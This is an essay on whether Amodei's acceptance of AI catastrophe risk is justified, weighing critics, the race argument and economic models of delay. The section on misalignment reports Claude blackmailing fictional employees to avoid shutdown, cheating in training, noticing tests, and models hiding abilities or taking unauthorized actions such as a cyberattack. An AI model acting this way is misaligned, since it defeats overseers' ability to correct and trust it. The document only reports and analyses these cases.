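Tegmark also wants AI development to continue. He proposes going "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals, while companies hold back AGI until they can show that it is safe. He thinks tool AI can deliver almost everything people are excited about, including better medicine, safer roads and cleaner energy. If so, AGI would add risk for very little extra benefit. Amodei's forecast of a compressed 21st century, with a century of cures in a decade, gives some reason to doubt that tool AI can deliver this much, because the forecast depends on AI that does a biologist's whole job. A tool that speeds up one step of research would probably bring only some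 of those cures sooner.

### Critics who think the risk is far higher

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject both Amodei's figure and his decision to build. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the dangers of AI for two decades, and Soares is its president. The central claim of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, with consequences that threaten humanity's survival, according to AI Frontiers' summary. Their publisher, Penguin, calls such an AI a "global suicide bomb" and describes the book as a call for an immediate halt.

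Yudkowsky and Soares don't need an argument about consent, because nobody would knowingly agree to near-certain death. The "anyone" in their book's title also includes Anthropic, since on their view a careful company that succeeds in building superhuman AI kills people as surely as a careless one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the January 2026 essay, is nearly as pessimistic. He thinks the world is on a path "likely to kill literally everyone" and was dismayed that the most responsible of the AI chiefs offered only a slight slowing. Most researchers are less alarmed. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent, or 10 percent when the question was about losing control of AI. The consent objection would apply even at 5 percent, because that is still far more risk than any regulator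 would allow for a plane.

Some of the objectors have worked at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well while people at OpenAI had not absorbed them. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, quotes him as explaining that Anthropic goes ahead because its staff think nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk".

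Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, largely backed Coxon, though he spoke only for himself. He said that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have no reliable way to align it, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he adds that senior employees are generally the most worried. Coxon had little to gain by exaggerating, since he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

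Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic that February, is a less clear case. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes his complaint that the safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". But Global News reports that he was worried about a "whole series of interconnected crises", not only AI, and that he wanted to study poetry. His resignation letter is better evidence of pressure inside Anthropic than of a belief that nobody should build AI.

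### Whether misalignment is probable

Amodei's first reply is to the pessimists' view of misalignment, which means AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend. In his January 2026 essay he rejects their usual argument. They argue that a model trained on many different tasks, such as writing software, proving theorems and designing drugs, learns to seek power in general because gaining power helps with nearly all of them. The model then seeks power in the real world, they say, at people's expense.

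Amodei thinks this argument treats a vague point about incentives as proof. He says it assumes that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that a model learns many humanlike characters from the human writing it trains on, and that later training mostly selects among them. This is part of why he doesn't think theory shows that disaster is probable.

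Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, answers that the number of goals is irrelevant. He argues that a superintelligence that wanted paperclips, staples and a hundred other things would be just as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips. Theorists like to use the single-goal example because it makes the reasoning easier to follow. Mowshowitz adds that power is useful for almost any mixture of goals, and that an AI guided by virtues or rules could also conclude that it should have more power.

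Their answer weakens Amodei's criticism of the theory but not his doubt about the conclusion. An AI can have an incentive without acting on it. A programming model could in principle finish its work more reliably by first taking over the world's computers, but its training has taught it to start on the code. Mowshowitz expects such habits to fade as systems become more capable and act closer to optimally. Nobody has observed a system that capable, so neither side can settle the question with evidence.

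Amodei's own, more modest worry is that models behave strangely for many reasons, and that some of this behavior could be both persistent and destructive. An AI might decide from its reading about ethics that humans deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and must defeat the other players. In a laboratory test, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down. In another experiment, it cheated during training after being told not to, decided that it was a bad person, and began to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic solved that problem by telling Claude that cheating was allowed. Testing before release may not catch such problems, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that it was in a test. By September 2026, Nolan reports, models in internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI had also taken unauthorized actions in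 the real world, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Amodei's arguments are a reasonable answer to people who think disaster is nearly certain, but they don't answer the consent objection. He explains why the risk may be closer to 25 percent than to 95, and someone can accept his explanation and still think 25 percent is too high.

Harlan Stewart, another critic quoted by Mowshowitz, accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had enough evidence that it was not. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". The comparison is a little unfair because the 2023 rule was about what Anthropic itself should assume, while the 2026 passage is mainly about what governments should impose on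 others. Amodei also wrote that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept significant costs. But regulators require an aircraft company to show that its plane is safe before it carries passengers. By that standard, Stewart is right about the burden of proof.

### The race argument

Amodei's main reply is the race argument, that other companies will build powerful AI even if Anthropic refuses. A person can avoid a dangerous plane by not boarding it, but he thinks everyone would still face the risk from AI if Anthropic refused to build it.

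Amodei made his fullest argument against stopping AI in January 2026, when he called the idea of stopping it, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. If one company doesn't build it, he argued, others will "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop because the technology is so valuable and an agreement would be so hard to enforce.

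Amodei did see room for a "slight moderation". If democracies denied authoritarian states advanced chips and the equipment to make them, they might gain a lead of a few years, which they could use to build more carefully and still finish first. Shared laws would keep their own companies from racing one another.

Tegmark had already attacked the 2024 essay's version of this plan, in which a coalition of democracies would gain its lead partly by "scaling quickly". In *The Hopium Wars* he distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes. He thinks AI is a suicide race because companies are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He also argues that an American attempt to win would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety.

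The disagreement depends heavily on the size of the risk. At 25 percent, a democracy that wins has a three-in-four chance of keeping what it won, so Amodei can reasonably fear a dictatorship's victory more than his own side's. If losing control is close to certain, as Tegmark seems to think at the present speed, it hardly matters who wins. One commenter under Tegmark's post suspected that Amodei considers permanent authoritarian rule, if nobody acts to prevent it, much more likely than an AI takeover. This is a guess, but it would explain much of his strategy.

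Tegmark concludes that the only winning move is not to play, but if one side stops and the other builds AGI, both still lose. Another commenter pointed out that the winning move is therefore agreement. Tegmark answers that countries can act first and agree later. They adopted safety standards for drugs and aircraft to protect their own citizens and coordinated with one another afterward, and he thinks the United States and China could each restrict AGI for the same reason. That is plausible if both governments believe the danger is real, but in January 2026 Amodei thought that many American policymakers did not believe this.

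Amodei's claim that stopping is untenable has weaknesses. He distrusts confident predictions about AI derived from theory, yet he is confident about what governments would never agree to, in a situation he considers unprecedented. He calls the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling, but the belief that nobody can stop is too, since every company that holds it keeps going and gives the others a reason to do the same. His plan for moderation also assumes that governments can control the chip supply. If they can do that well enough to delay China by years, they have at least part of what they would need to enforce a treaty.

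Mowshowitz made the more practical complaint that Amodei could have thought a slowdown impossible at present and still asked governments to prepare for one, an option the January essay doesn't discuss. By September Amodei was himself calling for AI companies to slow down, so he no longer held the strongest version of the claim that a slowdown was impossible.

Every company that accepts the race argument can also use it to excuse itself, by saying that the others are less careful. Each has an interest in reaching that conclusion. Coxon asked researchers at the AI companies whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", which fairly summarized the reasoning he had left behind.

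### Competing on safety

Anthropic answers that it changes how the race to build AI is run. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be the safest. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he describes a carrot and a stick. His example of the carrot is Google DeepMind, which took up research into the inner workings of AI models after Anthropic began it. He has known DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for 15 years. The stick is the embarrassment companies face when most of the industry follows a good practice and they don't. They then adopt it "grudgingly", sometimes while pretending to do something else.

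There is some evidence that this works. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic was the first company with a responsible scaling policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google later adopted similar frameworks. According to the January essay, other companies have also adopted parts of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, and some have installed filters against biological weapons.

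Copying a safeguard helps only if the safeguard works. Häggström argues that the tests behind these frameworks will fail when they matter most. He says that no finite set of tests can cover everything a model might meet after release, and that a sufficiently clever model could hide its abilities from the testers. Amodei's remarks about Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that he shares the second worry.

He also concedes that competition on safety has limits. In the January essay he expected the commercial race to intensify and make it "increasingly hard" for companies to focus on controlling their models. He wrote that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best behave well, and that legislation is the only solution. Embarrassment probably works better on companies that already care about their reputation for safety.

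### The risk with and without Anthropic

Amodei's 25 percent is a forecast for a world that includes Anthropic and all its competitors. It doesn't separate out Anthropic's effect, so it doesn't show that Anthropic itself imposes a one-in-four risk on everyone, or that the company helps.

Whether Anthropic should take part depends on how its presence changes the risk. Suppose the risk would be 27 percent if Anthropic did not exist. Taking part helps if it lowers the risk to 25 percent, and does harm if it speeds up the race and raises the risk to 29 percent. Amodei has given a figure only for the world as it is, so we can't tell from it whether Anthropic's presence raises or lowers the risk.

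The result could go either way. Suppose Anthropic has a 30 percent chance of being the first to build powerful AI, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if it is first and 27 percent if another company is. The overall risk is then 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.27, or about 25 percent. But competition from Anthropic might make the other companies hurry, which would raise the risk if one of them is first.

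| Risk if another company is first | Overall risk with Anthropic | Compared with 27 percent without it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 percent | 25 percent | Helps |
| 30 percent | 27 percent | No difference |
| 33 percent | 29 percent | Harms |

In this example Anthropic is much safer than its rivals, but the benefit disappears if the risk from those rivals rises by three percentage points.

The example also assumes that only the first company to succeed matters. That might be true if the first powerful AI could protect people from later ones. It is a bad assumption for terrorism, because an attacker can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards. If the other companies together create a 27 percent risk and Anthropic adds an independent 3 percent, the total is 1 − 0.73 × 0.97, or about 29 percent. Even a careful company then raises the total risk, unless it also makes the others safer or helps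 to defend against them.

A good outcome would only partly answer the objection that most people never consented to the risk. A passenger who grabs the wheel of an out-of-control bus doesn't need everyone's permission if she really does make a crash less likely. Anthropic has a similar defense if it lowers the risk from 27 to 25 percent. The industry as a whole has no such defense, because the companies together are creating a danger that most people never accepted. Anthropic's defense therefore comes with a duty to help stop the industry from creating that danger, if it can.

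### Whether Anthropic has slowed the race or sped it up

Amodei claims that Anthropic lowers the chance of catastrophe more than it raises it, and so concedes that it does some of both. Nobody appears to have measured either effect, and the available evidence is mixed.

The clearest case of restraint is the first version of Claude. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had it before OpenAI released ChatGPT but held it back for roughly six months. The company was unsure how safe it was and did not want to "kick off a race". He thinks the delay had real commercial costs. ChatGPT started a race anyway, which supports his view that others will build what Anthropic does not. But Anthropic still became one of the industry's leaders, so a company can fall six months behind and recover, and holding back may cost less than the race argument implies.

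Anthropic also kept Mythos from general release in 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Nolan reports that after the unauthorized actions in testing that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI took steps to pause training while they investigated. Both were also reportedly working on more powerful models, and OpenAI had begun training one on August 28.

The evidence that Amodei and Anthropic sped up AI development is at least as strong. His work at OpenAI on scaling helped establish the method the whole industry now uses. The AI Corner quotes him recalling that few people at the time believed larger models would keep getting better. That work came before Anthropic existed, so it is stronger evidence about him than about the company. But in June 2026 he said Anthropic was planning for its computing power to grow tenfold every year, although he already thought its models were far ahead. Competitors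 who want to catch up have to spend more and move faster. In January he had written that AI was already doing much of Anthropic's programming and "substantially accelerating" its work on the next generation of models.

A company that is far ahead has more room to be careful than one struggling to keep up. Amodei wants democracies to use their lead over authoritarian states this way, and the same reasoning applies to Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Anthropic used up some of that lead by withholding Mythos, and planning for ten times the computing power each year would extend it.

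## The objection that slowing down costs more lives than it saves

Other critics think Amodei is too cautious. They argue that if his 2024 essay is right, powerful AI will lead to cures for most diseases within about a decade, so every month of delay means more people die of illnesses that doctors could soon have treated.

### Collison's question and Amodei's answer

John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, raised the objection with Amodei in August 2025 on his podcast, Cheeky Pint. The forum post *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reproduces the exchange. Collison noted that Amodei had talked about AI producing economic growth of 10 percent a year, and asked whether the big risk was therefore that governments "slightly misregulated" AI or slowed it down, and people missed out on a great deal of welfare.

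Amodei first answered from experience, saying he understood "the stakes of not making progress fast enough" because he had lost family members to diseases that became curable a few years later. He had told part of this story on another podcast a week earlier. According to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025), his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 percent to roughly 95 percent within three or four years. On those figures, the later treatment would have saved about nine in ten of the patients who died under the earlier one. Amodei said this is why he gets very angry when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down.

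Amodei still told Collison that some of the dangers could threaten civilization, and that people should not take "idle chances" with them. He did not want to stop or pause AI, and thought it impossible anyway because rival countries would carry on and "many trillions of dollars of capital" were already lined up against him. He preferred safety measures that slowed AI only a little or not at all. If growth fell from 10 percent to 9, he said, the lost point could "buy insurance against all of these risks". Since AI can advance so quickly, he was more afraid that it would overheat, and he compared his aim to focusing a reaction without stopping it.

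Amodei did not work out what would be lost by accepting slower growth as insurance against AI risks. After ten years, an economy growing at 10 percent a year is 2.59 times its original size. One growing at 9 percent is 2.37 times its original size and needs about one more year to reach 2.59. If medicine slowed in the same proportion, a cure due in the tenth year would arrive in the eleventh, and some patients would die waiting for it. Whether the slowdown is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes, which he did not estimate either.

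In a 2023 essay on the costs of caution, the journalist Kelsey Piper took up a complaint from a man on Twitter, who asked supporters of a moratorium on AI to think of people too ill to wait for it to end. She wrote that about 150,000 people die every day, nearly all from causes that advanced enough medicine could prevent, and that five million families a year lose a child under five. She expected AI to do the work of hundreds of millions of excellent medical researchers, compared with the tens of thousands the world has now. A cure for cancer that people might otherwise have expected in 2200 could then come within years.

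Piper still wanted companies to move much more slowly because she judged the risk of an irreversible catastrophe too high. She held this view even though her grandparents were in their nineties and she thought hurrying AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. A person can therefore take into account all the deaths that delay would cause and still favor it, because the disagreement is about how much risk the benefits justify.

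### How much risk the benefits could justify

The Stanford economist Charles Jones models that trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which an economics journal published in 2024. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in each year that people use it. He calls his risk values "completely made up" and uses them to see what the choice to use such an AI depends on.

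As people get richer they have more to lose. Jones measures this by dividing the value of a year of life by a year's spending. For the average American, that is about $250,000 divided by about $40,000, or roughly 6. In his model, people should use the AI as long as this ratio is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Here that is 10% ÷ 1% = 10, so they should start, and stop when they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years' spending.

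How soon they reach that point depends on how fast extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma).

- If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, however rich a person already is. People should use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich. Their total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 percent.
- If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. An average American life scores 6 on Jones's scale, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. People should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk.

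If the risk is 2 percent a year, the growth rate divided by the risk is 5. That is below 6, so the average American should never switch the AI on. Poorer people would accept more risk. With γ at 2, the average American should tolerate a risk of up to about 1.7 percent a year, and someone who spends half as much should tolerate up to 4 percent.

Jones then treats the risk as a single gamble that people take when they adopt AI, and calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. He assumes that without AI, incomes grow by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year.

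| γ | AI brings 10 percent growth | AI brings infinite wealth | AI brings 10 percent growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because rich people gain little from more money. Each extra year of life, by contrast, adds a whole year of well-being. Jones says lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". In his model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With the future slightly discounted, the longer life is worth about a third more, which alone justifies roughly a 25 percent chance of losing it.

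If Amodei's catastrophe means extinction, his 10 to 25 percent estimate falls between the two sets of answers. With γ at 2, that risk is far too high to accept for faster growth alone, but acceptable for faster growth plus a doubled lifespan. Amodei predicts both benefits, though the doubled lifespan is the least certain of his health forecasts.

Curing the main diseases would probably not be enough to double life expectancy. Jones assumes the same death rate at every age, so halving that rate doubles life expectancy. But an adult's chance of dying doubles about every eight years, so halving it at every age would add only about eight years of life. The 25 to 30 percent limits apply only if medicine slows aging itself.

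The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many people to the dangers of AI, arrives at a much higher limit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive is going to die anyway. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

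Bostrom counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone, average life expectancy still rises as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent.

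This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, Bostrom's limit would be 33 percent. With Amodei's figure of a 150-year lifespan, people would have about 120 years left, and the limit would be 67 percent. The calculation also gives the thousandth year of a life the same value as the coming year. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, although it is an even bet in this simple version of his model.

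### What a year's delay costs

Jones's limits and Bostrom's 97 percent show when having AI is better than never having it, not that people should hurry. Jones points out that it may be best to wait until safety work has lowered the risk. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), Houlden extended Jones's model to allow for pauses. After correcting a coding error in 2025, Houlden found that some pause is worthwhile under certain assumptions.

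Suppose that AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, that the catastrophe would kill everyone, and that only people now alive count. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people would die during a year's delay. In a world of 8.2 billion people, one percentage point of extinction risk is an expected loss of 82 million lives. A year's delay therefore breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.67 percentage points (55 ÷ 82). During a 90-day delay, 13.5 million people would die, so it breaks even at about 0.16 points.

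More recent data slightly raise the estimated death toll from waiting. INED's *All countries*, a table of UN estimates from the French demographic institute, puts the 2026 population at 8.3 billion and the death rate at 7.7 per 1,000. That is about 64 million deaths a year, or 175,000 a day. The break-even points become 0.77% for a year, which is the world's annual death rate, and 0.19% for 90 days.

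These numbers are small compared with Amodei's. At a 25 percent risk of extinction, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it removed about 3 percent of that risk. At 10 percent, it would have to remove about 8 percent of the risk. But someone who puts the risk at half a percent should refuse to wait a year even if waiting made AI perfectly safe. People who agree about the value of a life can therefore disagree about delay if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

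All three assumptions are extreme, and changing them moves the result in different directions.

| Change to the assumptions | Points of risk a year's delay must remove | Points a 90-day delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| AI eventually prevents only half of deaths | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| The benefits have a 60 percent chance of arriving | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Each patient saved gains 10 years, while extinction costs 40 years a person | 0.19 | 0.05 |
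| The catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| People born in the next 100 years also count | 0.30 | 0.07 |

AI would not end all deaths at once, but the harm from a delay depends less on how quickly the cures arrive than on how many deaths AI would eventually prevent. If a delay pushes every cure back by a year, the additional deaths equal one year of the deaths that AI would eventually prevent, whether the cures come together or over a decade. Some people would still die from accidents and poor health services. The benefits may also never arrive. The 60 percent chance that they do assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and, if there is no catastrophe, an 80 percent chance that the benefits arrive.

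The harm from a delay also depends on the ages of the people who die. According to UN News (2024), 17 percent of deaths in 1995 occurred at age 80 or above, and more than half will by the late 2050s. If AI cured diseases without slowing aging, many of the patients it saved would live only a few more years, so counting deaths would greatly overstate the harm from a delay. If AI made old people young again, they would gain as much as anyone, and the break-even point would stay at 0.77.

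Delay is harder to justify if the catastrophe falls short of extinction. A disaster that killed 830 million people would be a tenth as bad as extinction by this count, so a delay would have to reduce the risk by ten times as many percentage points. Amodei has not said how much of his 10 to 25 percent is extinction. The count also leaves out harms other than death. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might kill relatively few people, and so would count as a minor event.

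The last change makes delay less harmful relative to extinction. About 133 million people are born each year, or some 13 billion in a century at that rate. Extinction would prevent all those lives, while a year's delay would not harm most of those people, because the cures would already exist when they were born.

On the basic assumptions, Amodei's slowdown would put medicine about a year behind by the end of a decade, so it would be justified if it reduced extinction risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

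### How long to wait

Bostrom's paper also covers timing. He assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. The best time to wait, in years, is

(1/s) × ln[r × (m₀ + s) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here r is the risk if people launch superintelligence today, s is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, and m₁ is the yearly death rate after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

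If the risk is 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work is slow but still useful. Fast safety work makes a long wait unnecessary, and waiting doesn't help if the work achieves nothing.

The best wait changes as Bostrom adds more considerations. It rises from eight months to 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3 percent a year. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, they should launch immediately. If they are somewhat reluctant to gamble with their lives, the best wait is 1.1 years.

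Bostrom's choice of death rate makes waiting look deadlier than it is. He derives the annual death rate, m₀, from the 40 years that the average person has left, as 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5 percent. In a world of 8.3 billion people, that would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million. The figures differ because he assumes that people are equally likely to die at any age. Real death rates are low for the young and rise steeply later, so far fewer than one person in 40 dies each year.

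Putting the actual rate of 0.77 percent into his formula gives much longer waits for risks in Amodei's range.

| Risk today | Share of remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Best wait with Bostrom's death rate | Best wait with the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | None | 4.6 years |
| 25% | 10% | 2.8 years | 13 years |
| 10% | 50% | 1.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 25% | 50% | 2.9 years | 4.6 years |

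The 13-year figure is somewhat too high, because today's population would age during so long a wait and die at a higher rate. The error is smaller for the shorter waits. These figures again count all of Amodei's risk as extinction, and length of life is the only part of the model they include.

Bostrom also doubts that progress in safety work is steady. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system and can test it, perhaps for a few weeks or months, and then somewhat more slowly for about a year. He therefore suggests moving quickly to the point where AGI is possible and pausing briefly before releasing it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts a few months to a few years.

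The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old, sick or poor has less to lose from a failed launch and may not survive a long wait. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore favors an earlier launch. He expects people's wishes for their relatives to roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might prefer a later date for her grandchildren's sake while they might want an earlier one for hers.

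### Whether only living people count

Bostrom's conclusion surprised people who knew his earlier work, in which he had argued that preventing extinction matters above all because of the huge number of people who could live in the future. Futurism quotes him calling himself "a fretful optimist" and saying that some of the doomers' arguments had irked him. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's leaders, summarized the paper in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026), and wrote in the item's heading that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it".

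In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage Amodei, whom he already considers too eager. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and considers how long and how well people would live, with little regard for what they want. He thinks that if ordinary people were asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, they would not say 95 percent, or even 1 percent, but would find the question absurd. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

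Häggström's example shows how much the calculation differs from ordinary preferences, though people's first reaction to a strange offer is a poor guide to its value. A patient with months to live might answer differently from a healthy student, as Bostrom's account of the old and sick implies.

A critic commenting on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imagined everyone becoming infertile but living happily until death. The critic argued that practically any politician would call this a catastrophe, yet it would harm nobody if only the well-being of living people mattered. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. He noted that they spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on the comforts of people now alive, and leave large debts to their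 successors.

Both can be right, since people may care less about future generations than about their neighbors and still care a good deal whether those generations exist. Another participant suggested a way to include this concern without counting the unborn. Many living people want their children, and humanity, to survive. If their wishes count as well as their years of life, extinction is worse for them than Bostrom's calculations imply. Jones's model has a similar omission. It treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people, though he acknowledges that many people think the first is worse.

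If the distant future counts fully, almost any reduction in extinction risk justifies a delay. Paul Christiano, a former colleague of Amodei's at OpenAI, argued in 2014 that material progress must level off long before human history ends. On this view, faster growth today helps the next few generations, but people in the far future will reach the same plateau either way. A year's delay would then matter very little in the long run compared with extinction. The person who posted Collison's interview used this argument against his question.

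Waiting is still risky on this view, because something else might destroy humanity first. Binder (2021) weighed that danger against the risk from AI in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised at how easily it could become rational to accept an AI risk of a few percent. Jones also found that caring more about the future can favor developing AI, if AI lengthens the lives of future generations too. In one of his examples, a planner who valued all generations equally would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan. But the example assumes that the planner must choose between AI now and no AI ever. If the planner could wait ten years for a safer version, future generations would get their longer lives anyway.

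*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* favors faster AI development and rejects appeals to the far future altogether. It argues that nobody can predict a policy's effects over a billion years. It also argues that an asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth for good, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would probably build their own civilization. On this view, the disaster would kill the eight billion people now alive but would not eliminate the whole future.

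This argument depends on whether a civilization of machines would be worth having. The writer thinks computers could have experiences that matter as much as ours, but that is unproven. Even if they could, people might reasonably object to being replaced. The point about prediction is weaker for this policy than for most, since at least one consequence of human extinction is easy to foresee, which is that no more people would be born.

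### Whether waiting makes AI safer

The same writer thinks a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would not. The break-even calculation supports both judgments. The one-year delay would save an expected 830 million lives and lose about 64 million, while the ten-year delay would save 83 million and lose at least 640 million. To break even, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about eight points.

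The writer doubts that waiting would remove nearly that much risk. Planes, cars, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. On this view, a pause would interrupt that process.

That history supports releasing AI systems whose failures people can survive. Engineers can learn from a plane crash, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI failure that killed everyone. A slowdown need not stop the learning, because people could keep using and fixing existing models while companies held back more powerful ones. They could also use existing models for medical research, which would reduce the number of lives lost to the delay.

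Bostrom adds that a pause could make things worse. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. Research may move to less careful companies or countries. Computer chips and methods may keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance suddenly when it ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent, in which case the cures would never come. He considers these outcomes plausible but does not estimate how likely they are. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

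He sees fewer of these dangers when the leading company uses up its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new government powers and ends when a competitor catches up. Few people would die because of the delay, since other companies would bring the cures at nearly the same time. For the same reason, the pause may do little to reduce the risk unless the company learns something that makes its competitors' systems safer too. In early 2026 Bostrom thought the leading company was only a few months ahead.

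## Amodei's change of position on slowing AI in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei thought that stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. By the end of November he had postponed the training of Anthropic's next model and asked Congress to limit how fast any company could use AI to build better AI. He changed his position in steps, which he set out in three essays.

### June: safety tests on the model of aviation

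Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked governments for transparency rules that would make AI companies disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Amodei explains in the June essay that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks.

Mythos, the model Anthropic kept from general release because of its hacking ability, convinced him that this was no longer enough. He thought biological dangers might come next, followed by AI systems acting dangerously on their own. He proposed binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft.

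- A qualified outside tester would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner.
- The government could block a model's release if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of those four areas. The law would include protections against political favoritism.
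- The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.
- Companies would have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

These rules mainly covered release, and Amodei did not ask companies to slow their research. He wrote that the most powerful systems might come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, "perhaps relatively soon", and that governments might then need harsher measures. But he added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

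Amadori, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, replied that governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI, not only its deployment. A model can do damage while its makers are still testing it, as OpenAI's models did that summer.

In July, Amodei signed an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies. It asked for the means to slow AI development deliberately if that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists several other Anthropic co-founders among the signatories and quotes the company's endorsement, which cited its own research on AI that helps build better AI.

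### September: two reasons to slow down

Amodei opened his September 12 essay with the promise of cures, as he often does, and said he had survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He then wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies make their models more capable, and gave two reasons.

His first reason was recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI to build the next generation of AI. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of this process. He thought that if it continued unchecked, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

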